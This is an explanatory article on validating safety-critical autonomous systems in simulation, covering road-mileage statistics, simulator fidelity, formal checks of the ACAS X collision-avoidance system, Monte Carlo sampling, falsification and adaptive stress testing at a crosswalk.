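# Validating safety-critical autonomous systems in simulation: simulators that are too simple, simulators that are too complex, and the approximate methods between them

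## Why autonomous systems are tested in simulation

An autonomous system chooses its own actions while it operates. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, and the software that tells pilots on converging courses which should climb and which should descend. Mistakes by these systems can kill people, so developers and regulators want evidence that a system is safe before it goes into service. Engineers call gathering this evidence safety validation. Some of it happens on test tracks and public roads, but most happens in simulators, which are programs that imitate the system's surroundings closely enough for its software to act in them.

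Developers test autonomous systems in simulation partly because the alternatives are weak. Mathematical proof is poorly suited to systems as complicated as a modern car's driving software, and road testing takes far too long to expose events as rare as fatal crashes. But the more faithfully a simulator imitates the world, the longer each test takes.

### A car approaches a crosswalk

One small example can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. A car drives along a two-lane neighbourhood road towards a crosswalk, with no other traffic, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues chose this situation in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) because it was the simplest representative one they could find, and later papers reuse it with small changes. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and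 Kochenderfer, 2021), the car starts 55 metres from the crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour). The pedestrian starts at the edge of the street, 1.9 metres from the centre of the car's lane, and walks at 1 metre per second.

The *system under test* is the car's driving software, whose safety is in question. The *scenario* consists of the starting positions, the pedestrian and the range within which the pedestrian's behaviour may vary. A *run* is one execution of the scenario in a simulator. If the pedestrian keeps walking, the car won't hit them even if it doesn't brake, because it would need 4.9 seconds to arrive, and by then the pedestrian would have walked 4.9 metres and left the car's lane.

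A *disturbance* is anything the tester may vary during a run to cause trouble. The 2019 version uses six numbers per pedestrian at every time step: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each measured along and across the road. So the pedestrian can stop halfway or turn back, and the sensors can report the wrong position. A probability model assigns a likelihood to each disturbance. One setting in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the position error a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so an error of more than 0.6 metres along a given axis has a probability of about 1 in 370. A second setting raises the standard deviation to one metre, which makes errors that large common.

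A *failure* is a run that ends in an event the testers have defined in advance as unacceptable, here a collision with the pedestrian. The *failure rate* is the probability that a run ends in failure when disturbances occur as often as they would in real operation. Their frequency matters because a tester who can choose any disturbance can almost always force a failure, as Koren (2021) points out in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*. For example, the tester could make the pedestrian sprint at the bumper, but would learn much less about the car from that collision than from one that needs only a slight stumble and an ordinary sensor error.

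### Validation and proof

Engineers distinguish validation from verification, and a system can pass one but fail the other. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "verification" to mean proving that a system meets its requirements, and "validation" to mean ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it will operate.

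The car at the crosswalk is a good case. Its driving software is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues altered the formula so that it treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind, and since a crossing pedestrian has almost no speed along the road, the car stops. Suppose the written requirement were "brake for the nearest pedestrian in the road". One could prove that the program satisfies it. The car would still hit people who rush out from the kerb, because the software ignores them until they are in the road. (Its makers knew this. They wanted a flawed driver to test their search method on.)

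Formal verification tries to prove that no disturbance can lead to a collision, considering the car and its surroundings together. It needs a mathematical description of both and has to account for every possible course of events, which is why, as Corso and colleagues note, it often scales poorly. They judge that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. Such a proof is also impossible if pedestrians may do anything, since no car can avoid everyone who jumps in front of it. Someone has to decide which pedestrian behavior is reasonable, or how probable unreasonable behavior is, and formal verification provides no way to decide this.

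Validation often treats the system as a *black box*. The tester feeds in disturbances, observes the output, and accepts the system if an adequate search finds no failure or if the estimated failure rate falls below some threshold. Both criteria give weaker assurance than a proof, but they can be applied to systems that nobody can describe in equations.

### How many miles would be enough?

One way to find out whether a car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, calculated how long this would take. They started with the case most favourable to the car, a test in which it never fails.

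Let r be the probability of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate r would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r). For very small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

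n = −ln(1 − C) / r

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That distance comes from dividing about 3, the value for 95% confidence, by the 2013 rate. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive it.

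That is the minimum. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Koren mentions proposals for a stricter target, under which a self-driving car would count as safe enough only if it crashed no more than once in a billion miles. Showing this would take three billion miles without a crash. More common events require much less driving. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

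When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, Fortune, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers do, and 95% fewer that cause serious injury or death. The injury figure comes from 0.67 crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the reduction as 68% per mile,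 counting only crashes a person would typically report to the police.

The mileage problem has largely gone away for injuries on surface streets in the cities where these cars drive, but it remains for deaths. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

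The next software release is harder to evaluate, because no single version drove those 271 million miles. Waymo pools the crashes of all its releases because dividing the miles would leave each portion with less statistical power. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make firm conclusions difficult, since the technology may be different today from when it drove many of the miles. On the strictest view, miles driven by earlier releases do not count as evidence for a new one. Even at five million miles a week, one unchanged version would need more than a year to reach 275 million, and it would carry passengers throughout, so the evidence would come long after the decision to deploy it.

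Miles driven by an old version of a car can probably count towards confidence in a new one, provided there is reason to believe the new version is no worse. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Every developer takes precautions that justify some confidence before the car is driven, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds. Later work by the same researcher and colleagues tries to allow for changes in the car or its use. The researcher also concedes in the post that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. For a new release, that earlier confidence must come from something other than its own record on the road.

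Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven few miles there, and its cars had problems on Californian freeways in 2026. According to Sataua, incidents in May led to a restriction and corrective actions, and freeway rides gradually returned from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing this incident and another in which a car had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The changes made after May had not solved the problem, and an excellent record on surface streets could not show whether they would.

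Developers can use a simulator to test new software before anyone rides in the vehicle, and to stage events that no one would stage with real people. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Developers can repeat such a test on each release. The value of the results depends on how well the simulator matches real driving conditions.

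### What makes a simulator realistic

*Fidelity* is how close that match is, and its parts can vary independently. Koren and colleagues describe a high-fidelity simulator as one that has complex models of the sensors and physical motion and runs the car's full driving software. A low-fidelity simulator lacks most or all of these. To study the difference, they built pairs of crosswalk simulators, each pair differing in one respect. The table compares their variations. Its row on other road users draws on the 2019 paper, which lists what its simple pedestrian model leaves out.

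| Part | Low-fidelity crosswalk | Higher-fidelity crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The pedestrian's true position and velocity, plus random error | 30 laser beams spread over 180 degrees, with error in each distance reading |
| Motion | Every quantity rounded to one decimal place | The same quantities at 32-bit precision |
| Other road users | A pedestrian who on average holds course, whatever the car does | A pedestrian whose movements depend on place, attention and the approaching car |
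| Driving software | Acts directly on each noisy reading | Includes a tracker that filters successive readings |
| Time step | 0.5 seconds, 10 steps per run | 0.1 seconds, 50 steps per run |

Each of these simplifications can change who gets hit, even though none looks unreasonable. With a time step of half a second, a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second moves 5.6 metres per step, more than the length of most cars. If the simulator checks for contact only once per step, the car can skip over the pedestrian and the tester sees a safe run. This is a *missed failure*, one that a more accurate simulator or the real world would show but the simulator in use does not. A coarse time step can also cause a *spurious failure*, one that exists only because the simulator is inaccurate. For example, software that can react only twice a second may hit someone whom the same software would have avoided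 if it could react ten times a second.

Rounding speeds to one decimal place can keep a simulated car from slowing when it brakes gently. With steps of 0.1 seconds, braking at less than 0.5 metres per second squared changes the speed by less than 0.05 metres per second at each step, which rounds to zero. Removing the tracker can make the car brake unnecessarily. If position readings have a standard error of 0.2 metres, a pedestrian waiting 0.2 metres behind the kerb will appear to be in the road in about one reading in six, and a car that acts on raw readings will brake each time.

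Repairing these faults takes more computing time. Running five times as many steps takes roughly five times the work, even before any other improvement. In the laser version, the perception software tracks occupied space with 10,000 "particles", each a hypothesis about what is where and how it is moving. Five seconds of driving, or fifty steps, requires half a million particle updates, where the low-fidelity sensor needs a handful of additions. This is still a simple research simulator with one pedestrian. Industrial simulators such as NVIDIA's DriveSim, which Koren and colleagues also tried, need considerably more computation.

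### The dilemma

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that a simulation tends to be either too simple for its results to be relied on or "too complex to tractably compute". They point out that an autonomous system may meet many other actors, including people, while coping with uncertainty in its perception, its predictions and the response of its controls. Even the lone pedestrian at the crosswalk, with six numbers at each of 50 steps, requires 300 numbers per run. If each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹⁰ different runs. Testers commonly simplify the simulation by including fewer actors and giving each a narrower range of actions, but this may remove the complexity that produces rare and important failures.

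A test can be simplified in two ways. Removing the second pedestrian simplifies the scenario, while replacing a laser scanner with a noisy position reading simplifies the simulator. The 2020 paper argues mainly about scenarios and the 2021 paper about simulators, but both kinds of simplification save computing time by leaving out something that might have caused a crash. A simulator also need not be simple or complex throughout. A tester can model the sensors in detail and the pedestrians crudely, or the reverse, but it is hard to know in advance which part a given failure depends on.

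Koren and colleagues propose keeping the full complexity of the simulation and using approximate methods, which run only a small, carefully chosen share of the possible tests. Their own method, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to look for the most likely failure. If the search finds it, every other failure is at most as likely, so the tester gets an upper bound on the likelihood of any single failure as well as an example. They acknowledge that the search can settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. If the simulated pedestrians move unrealistically, the most likely failure in the simulator may be one that would not happen on a real street.

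## Up to 2015: simplified models checked in full, realistic models sampled at random

Researchers turned to approximate methods because two older ways of testing in simulation both have limits. One is to simplify the problem until a computer can check every case. The other is to keep a realistic simulator and run as many random tests as the budget allows. Engineers can also write test scenarios by hand, but Corso notes in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021) that these may miss failures nobody foresaw.

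### Counting the cases

An exhaustive check usually starts by dividing the world into a grid. If each road user is described by four variables (position and speed along the road, and position and speed across it) and each variable has ten levels, one road user has 10⁴ possible states. Any state of one road user can occur with any state of another, so two have 10⁸ joint states and four have 10¹⁶. A program that checks a million states per second would need a hundredth of a second for one road user and about 317 years for four.

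Ten levels is also coarse. If the grid covers 100 metres of road, each cell is 10 metres long, about two car lengths, so a car that stops short of the crosswalk may share a cell with one that stops on it. Doubling the levels for all 16 variables would multiply the number of states by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Even so, there are far fewer states than runs. Many runs pass through the same state, and if the future depends only on the present state, a computer has to work out what follows from each state only once. Dynamic programming does this backwards from the end of the run, finding the best action in every state. Reachability analysis computes every state the system can reach and checks whether any of them is a collision. Model checking tests whether a finite model satisfies a property written in formal logic, such as "the two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically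 at the same time".

However, the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, including the software's own memory. A car that acts on each sensor reading separately stores little, but if it uses the tracker from the laser version of the crosswalk, the tracker's 10,000 particles become part of the state.

Testers therefore simplify, which can rule out failures that depend on what they leave out. For example, a pedestrian might hesitate because of a cyclist, and the tracker might merge the two into one object. This failure cannot happen in a model that has no cyclist or no tracker, or in which the pedestrian always walks straight ahead. Simplified models are particularly likely to miss rare failures, since many of these need several uncommon things to happen together, and removing any one prevents the failure.

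### ACAS X on a small grid

ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend in the last minute before a possible collision, shows how much a good simplification can achieve. Its predecessor, TCAS, which is mandatory on large airliners, extrapolates both flight paths in straight lines and applies hand-written rules. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had advised a climb. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft.

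Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, described replacing the rules with a precomputed table of the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. A fine grid over every position and velocity of two aircraft would be enormous, so the designers used five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. That time can stand in for all the horizontal information because the airliner version gives only vertical advice (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

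The computation starts at zero seconds, where an altitude difference of less than 100 feet counts as a near mid-air collision and carries a large cost. It then steps back one second at a time. For each state s and advisory a, the expected cost with t seconds left is

T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min T_{t−1}(s′, a′)

Here c is the small penalty for issuing or changing an advisory, P is the probability that the next state is s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is taken over all next advisories a′. There are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, but at most about ten million states. In 2012, filling the table took ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer.

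The model behind the table has only two aircraft, and the intruder's vertical speed changes at random. When there are several intruders, ACAS X consults the table once for each and chooses the advisory whose worst outcome is least bad. This keeps the table small, but nobody has optimised the advice for three aircraft together.

Kochenderfer and colleagues then tested the table outside the model. They replayed radar tracks of more than 100,000 real encounters, generated random encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, and simulated particular flight procedures and deliberately difficult cases. ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The designers had left these approaches out of the optimisation because they are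 seldom dangerous unless someone makes a mistake. The omission led to unnecessary alerts rather than collisions, and the designers found the problem only because they also simulated situations missing from the model.

### What the grid does to the answer

The grid can distort results even if the underlying model is right. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) rebuilt the ACAS X model from published descriptions and varied its resolution. The original grid has 4,815,720 states and divides altitude into 100-foot steps, the same distance that defines a near collision. Making the steps for altitude and both vertical speeds five times finer raises the number of states to 535,756,520.

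Von Essen and Giannakopoulou evaluated the same table at several resolutions. The probability of a near collision was 4.85 in 10,000 with 50-foot steps and 2.90 in 10,000 with 10-foot steps and finer speed steps. Random simulation with no grid put it between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000, so the 50-foot grid gave nearly double the simulated risk. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but they point out that nothing guarantees the error will go in that direction. They also warn that the ranking of two competing tables can change from one grid to another.

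Their exhaustive check also found near collisions that random testing would probably have missed. Most near collisions in the model happened because the pilot reacted late or not at all, so they looked for ones in which the pilot always reacts immediately. In one of the most likely of these, the intruder climbs faster and then slower, at exactly the wrong moments. With such a pilot, the probability of a near collision from the worst starting position was 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, so random testing from that position would need about 43 million runs on average to find one.

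### Proofs about 649 billion situations

A proof can avoid the grid if the motion is simple enough to describe in equations. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used this approach to check the real table. For each advisory, they wrote a formula for the positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a near collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Checking a situation in the table then took only a little arithmetic.

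The table covers 187 directions and 37 speeds of relative horizontal motion, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 altitude differences and 33 states of the current advisory. That still makes 648,591,384,375 combinations, and Jeannin and colleagues checked all of them.

When Jeannin and colleagues assumed that pilots take three seconds to respond, they found that in 97.7% of the situations, either the advisory was safe or no available advisory could be proved safe. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion situations, a different advisory would have been provably safe. Many of these were false alarms, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system can correct it a second later. Others exposed real faults. In one case, two aircraft would have crossed in altitude safely, but ACAS X advised the climbing pilot to stop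 climbing, which put the aircraft on a collision course. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

The proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and no turns by either aircraft. It leaves out encounters with several intruders, coordination between two equipped aircraft, and the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground. Including those adjustments alone would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger. The check also covered only the table's grid points. ACAS X interpolates between these points and can choose an advisory that is not the best one at any surrounding point.

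*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later removed one of the strongest assumptions by letting the intruder manoeuvre. It treats the encounter as a game and proves that, from certain positions, the pilot can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does. The proof still has to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no pilot can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft, just as no car can be sure of avoiding a pedestrian who jumps in front of it.

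ACAS X, now an international standard, needed testing as well as proofs. Its developers simulated noisy sensors and varied pilots, including in some of the first adaptive stress tests, and then tested the system on aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that 279 scripted encounters in flight revealed several performance problems, and that a nine-month trial in ordinary operations led to further changes in the alerting and tracking software.

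### Random runs in a realistic simulator

The alternative, plain Monte Carlo sampling, leaves the simulator as it is and draws runs at random, with disturbances as frequent as in real operation. It works with any simulator, however complicated, and needs no grid. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs.

How accurate is that estimate? Count each run as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. If the true failure rate is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n independent runs is p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root gives the standard error, and dividing by p gives the error relative to the rate itself:

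relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1/√(np), and np is the expected number of failures. The accuracy therefore depends on how many failures the tester sees, regardless of the number of safe runs. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that means 10⁸ runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, they take three billion seconds, or about 95 years, on one machine. Halving the error would take four times as long.

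Kalra and Paddock used the same arithmetic to calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. A standard error of 10% corresponds to a margin of roughly 20% at 95% confidence, so the two calculations differ only in counting simulated runs instead of miles.

The random simulation by von Essen and Giannakopoulou fits the formula well. They wanted a 95% interval about 2% either side of the estimate and needed 38,796,000 runs. That was practical because each run was 40 steps of simple equations and they had chosen starting positions that made collisions likely. At 30 seconds a run, the same experiment would have taken 37 years. For a near collision with a probability of 10⁻⁹, Katz and colleagues say that testers must simulate billions of encounters. That figure is low, since a billion encounters would produce one near collision on average, and estimating the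 probability to within 10% would take a hundred billion.

As with road miles, showing that a failure rate is below a limit takes fewer runs than measuring the rate. For a limit of one in a million, 95% confidence requires three million runs without a failure, which take just under three years at 30 seconds each. But a system is unlikely to pass unless its failure rate is well below the limit.

Parallel computing shortens the wait considerably. Random runs do not depend on one another, so a thousand machines can do 95 years of computing in about 35 days. The developers of ACAS X ran billions of virtual flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a page published by MGHPCC, a Massachusetts computing centre. But a hundred million runs of 30 seconds still take about 830,000 machine-hours in total, and they have to be repeated when the software changes. Measuring a failure rate a thousand times lower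 takes a thousand times as many machine-hours.

Extra machines help even less with exhaustive checks. Each additional road user in the grid example multiplies the work by 10⁴, so a tester would need ten thousand times as many machines to add one pedestrian and finish in the same time. The speed-up is also less than proportional when the machines have to exchange results. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou got a speed-up of 8.93 times from 12 processor cores.

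Nor can more runs correct a wrong model of the disturbances. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues judged that existing validation methods for collision avoidance reflected sensor noise and variation in pilot behaviour only to a limited extent. If simulated pilots respond more reliably than real ones, a hundred million runs will give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. (Importance sampling, which runs dangerous cases more often and then corrects for doing so, reduces the number of runs but depends on the same model.)

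### Using near misses as a guide

Plain sampling records only whether a run ends in failure, so a run in which the car misses the pedestrian by ten centimetres counts as zero, the same as one in which it misses by ten metres. Early falsification methods also used how far each run was from failure. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, searched for failures with a random walk through the possible inputs, guided by a measure of this distance called *robustness*.

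Robustness measures how far a run is from breaking a requirement. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it fails. For two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once, the robustness at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). The robustness of the run is the smallest of these values.

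The search changes the disturbances slightly, runs the simulator again and compares the two scores. Simulated annealing, a common version of the method, always accepts a change that lowers the robustness. It accepts a change that raises the robustness by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes acceptance less likely. Accepting some of these changes helps the search escape points where every small change raises the robustness. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) found that searches guided by robustness produced failures in complex system models more consistently than uniform random sampling did.

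However, miss distance can mislead the search. The crosswalk car, for example, ignores pedestrians until they are in the road, so it passes close to one waiting right at the kerb and the miss distance is small. If the pedestrian steps out early, the car brakes and stops several metres away, which increases the miss distance. The search can therefore get stuck on scenarios in which the pedestrian waits at the kerb, even though a late dash into the road would cause a collision.

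Differences in scale between variables also cause trouble. Suppose two aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically. The robustness at that moment is 2,500, and it is still 2,500 if the vertical gap shrinks to 50 feet, so it doesn't reflect the search's progress in altitude. Corso and colleagues describe rescaling the variables as a remedy, but this requires knowing their ranges in advance. They also point out that the search space grows exponentially with the length of the run.

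### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Finding a failure quickly and measuring how often failures happen are different tasks. Corso and colleagues' 2020 survey divides safety validation into three tasks. In the table, x stands for all the disturbances in a run and p(x) for their probability, or probability density if they vary continuously.

| Task | What the tester computes | What the result shows |
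|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that leads to a failure | The system can fail |
| Most-likely-failure search | The x with the highest p(x) among those that lead to a failure | The most plausible way for it to fail |
| Failure-rate estimation | The total probability of every x that leads to a failure | How often it fails |

Falsification may find only a failure that is too unlikely to be useful, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the car's bumper. The most likely failure is more informative, but it does not give the overall failure rate. If a system has a million distinct ways to fail, each with a probability of one in a billion per run, it still fails once in a thousand runs.

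Falsification remains an active field, and it takes far fewer simulations than estimating a failure rate. *ARCH-COMP*, a yearly competition for verification tools, allows up to 1,500 simulations per search in its falsification category. At 30 seconds per simulation, a search takes up to twelve and a half hours, while estimating the failure rate of one in a million takes 95 years. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the competition's problems to test a language model as the searcher, with a limit of 100 simulations to keep costs down. It still includes uniform random sampling as a baseline.

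The competition scores tools on how many of ten searches find a failure and how many simulations they need on average, according to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). The first score is called the "falsification rate", but it measures the search tool and is unrelated to the system's failure rate. Neither score accounts for how likely the discovered failure is.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The system may be safe, or the search may have missed its failures. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of coverage that could help distinguish these cases. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball containing no tests in the space of possible disturbances. A small dispersion means that no large region is untested. Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, and the disturbance space for a run at the crosswalk has 300.

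## From 2015: searching a full simulator for its most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable failure, whereas a falsification tool can stop at the first one it finds, however unlikely. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and three co-authors introduced the method in 2015 to test prototypes of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes that work in much more detail. AST uses the simulator as it is and needs no grid or equations of motion. Unlike random sampling, it uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

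### The tester as opponent

AST starts from an optimisation problem. Let a_t be the disturbance at step t, s_t the state of the simulation, and E the set of states that count as failures. The tester wants the run that solves

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

All the randomness in the simulation comes from the disturbances, so the same starting state and the same sequence of disturbances always produce the same run. If the probability of each disturbance depends only on the current state, the probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances.

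At the crosswalk, solving this means choosing 300 numbers. AST chooses them six at a time by treating the test as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. In each state, an agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning methods learn by trial and error which actions earn the most total reward. In AST, the agent is the car's opponent and its actions are the disturbances. The car is part of the agent's environment.

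Lee and colleagues point out that simulated annealing and similar searches don't use this step-by-step structure. If the first two seconds of a run put the pedestrian in an awkward position, AST can keep those two seconds and vary only what follows.

The method needs three functions from the simulator. *Initialise* puts the simulator in its starting state. *Step* applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred. *IsTerminal* checks whether the run has ended, either in a failure or at its time limit, T. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), in which the disturbances alter the controller's input images, adds a separate function that checks for failure. Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, came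 with the AST Toolbox, an open-source Python package. The toolbox has templates for wrapping a simulator in these functions and ready-made versions of the main search algorithms, or solvers.

The reward makes the solver look for likely failures. In the 2021 version by Koren and colleagues, the reward R(s_t, a_t) is

- 0 if s_t is a failure;
- −∞ if the run reaches T without a failure;
- log P(a_t | s_t) at every other step.

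The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and it falls as the probability falls, so unlikely disturbances cost more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, since log p + log q = log(pq). The failure with the highest total reward is therefore the failure with the highest probability, and the infinite penalty rules out every safe run. (The 2020 formulation paper by Koren and colleagues puts a minus sign in front of a term that it recommends making proportional to log P. Taken literally, that would reward unlikely disturbances, but the accompanying text makes clear that the authors intended the opposite.)

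An infinite penalty gives every safe run the same score, so it does not help a solver that hasn't found a crash. Most implementations use a large finite penalty and add the miss distance. In the 2019 crosswalk study, the penalty for a safe run is 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The constant must be large enough that even a very unlikely crash scores better than any safe run.

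### Three steps at the crosswalk

Suppose that in each of three steps a pedestrian walks normally with probability 0.9, hesitates with probability 0.09, or dashes forward with probability 0.01. Four of the 27 possible runs end in a crash. One is dash, normal, normal, with probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The other three are the orderings of two hesitations and one normal step, each with probability 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.00729.

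With natural logarithms, the reward is −0.105 for a normal step, −2.408 for a hesitation and −4.605 for a dash. Three normal steps total only −0.32, but they end safely and incur the infinite penalty. The run with the dash totals −4.82 and each run with two hesitations totals −4.92, so AST returns the run with the dash.

Yet hesitation causes most of the crashes. The three hesitation runs have a combined probability of 0.0219, against 0.0081 for the dash, so an engineer who fixed only the dash, the failure that AST returned, would prevent 27% of crashes. The search compares single runs and doesn't add up the probabilities of different runs that lead to the same kind of failure.

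The result also depends on how finely the model divides behaviour. Suppose the model distinguished a dash that veers left from one that veers right, each with a probability of 0.005, and both led to a crash. Each run would then have a probability of 0.00405, and AST would return a hesitation instead, even though the pedestrian and the car had not changed.

The example also shows that the bound claimed in the 2020 formulation paper covers only individual failures. No single failure has a probability above 0.0081, but the probability of a crash of any kind is 0.03, 3.7 times as high. Multiplying 0.0081 by the number of possible runs gives an upper limit on the total probability, but that limit is a weak 0.22 here and is useless for the real crosswalk, which has 10⁹⁰ possible runs. Estimating the total requires other methods.

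Even the bound on single failures holds only if the search has found the true optimum. If the search stopped at "hesitate, hesitate, normal", the bound would be 0.00729, which is too low because the dash is more probable than that.

### Searching ACAS X by choosing random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program with hidden internal memory. Lee and colleagues could neither read nor set the simulation's full state, so they had the solver choose a random seed at each step. A simulator's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so each seed determines the disturbances in its step. Replaying the list of seeds returns the simulation to the same state, even though nobody can read that state in full.

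The solver was Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from game-playing programs. It grows a tree in which every branch is a seed. At a point s that is already in the tree, it follows the seed a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q is the average reward that followed when the search took seed a from s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search chose a there. The second term is large for seeds the search has seldom tried, and c sets the term's weight. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds a new one at a point only while the number already tried there is below 0.5 × N(s)^0.85, which is about 177 after 1,000 visits. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a point, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

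Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each. They drew starting positions from a statistical model built from US radar data and selected ones likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The simulated sensors had no noise. The pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one, so the solver could cause near collisions only by changing how they flew otherwise. It found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, it found 25. These counts are not failure rates, because the researchers favoured dangerous starting positions and the solver searched for collisions.

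Lee and colleagues gave plain Monte Carlo sampling the same computing time on a laptop as the tree search, and it found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near collisions as its computing time increased.

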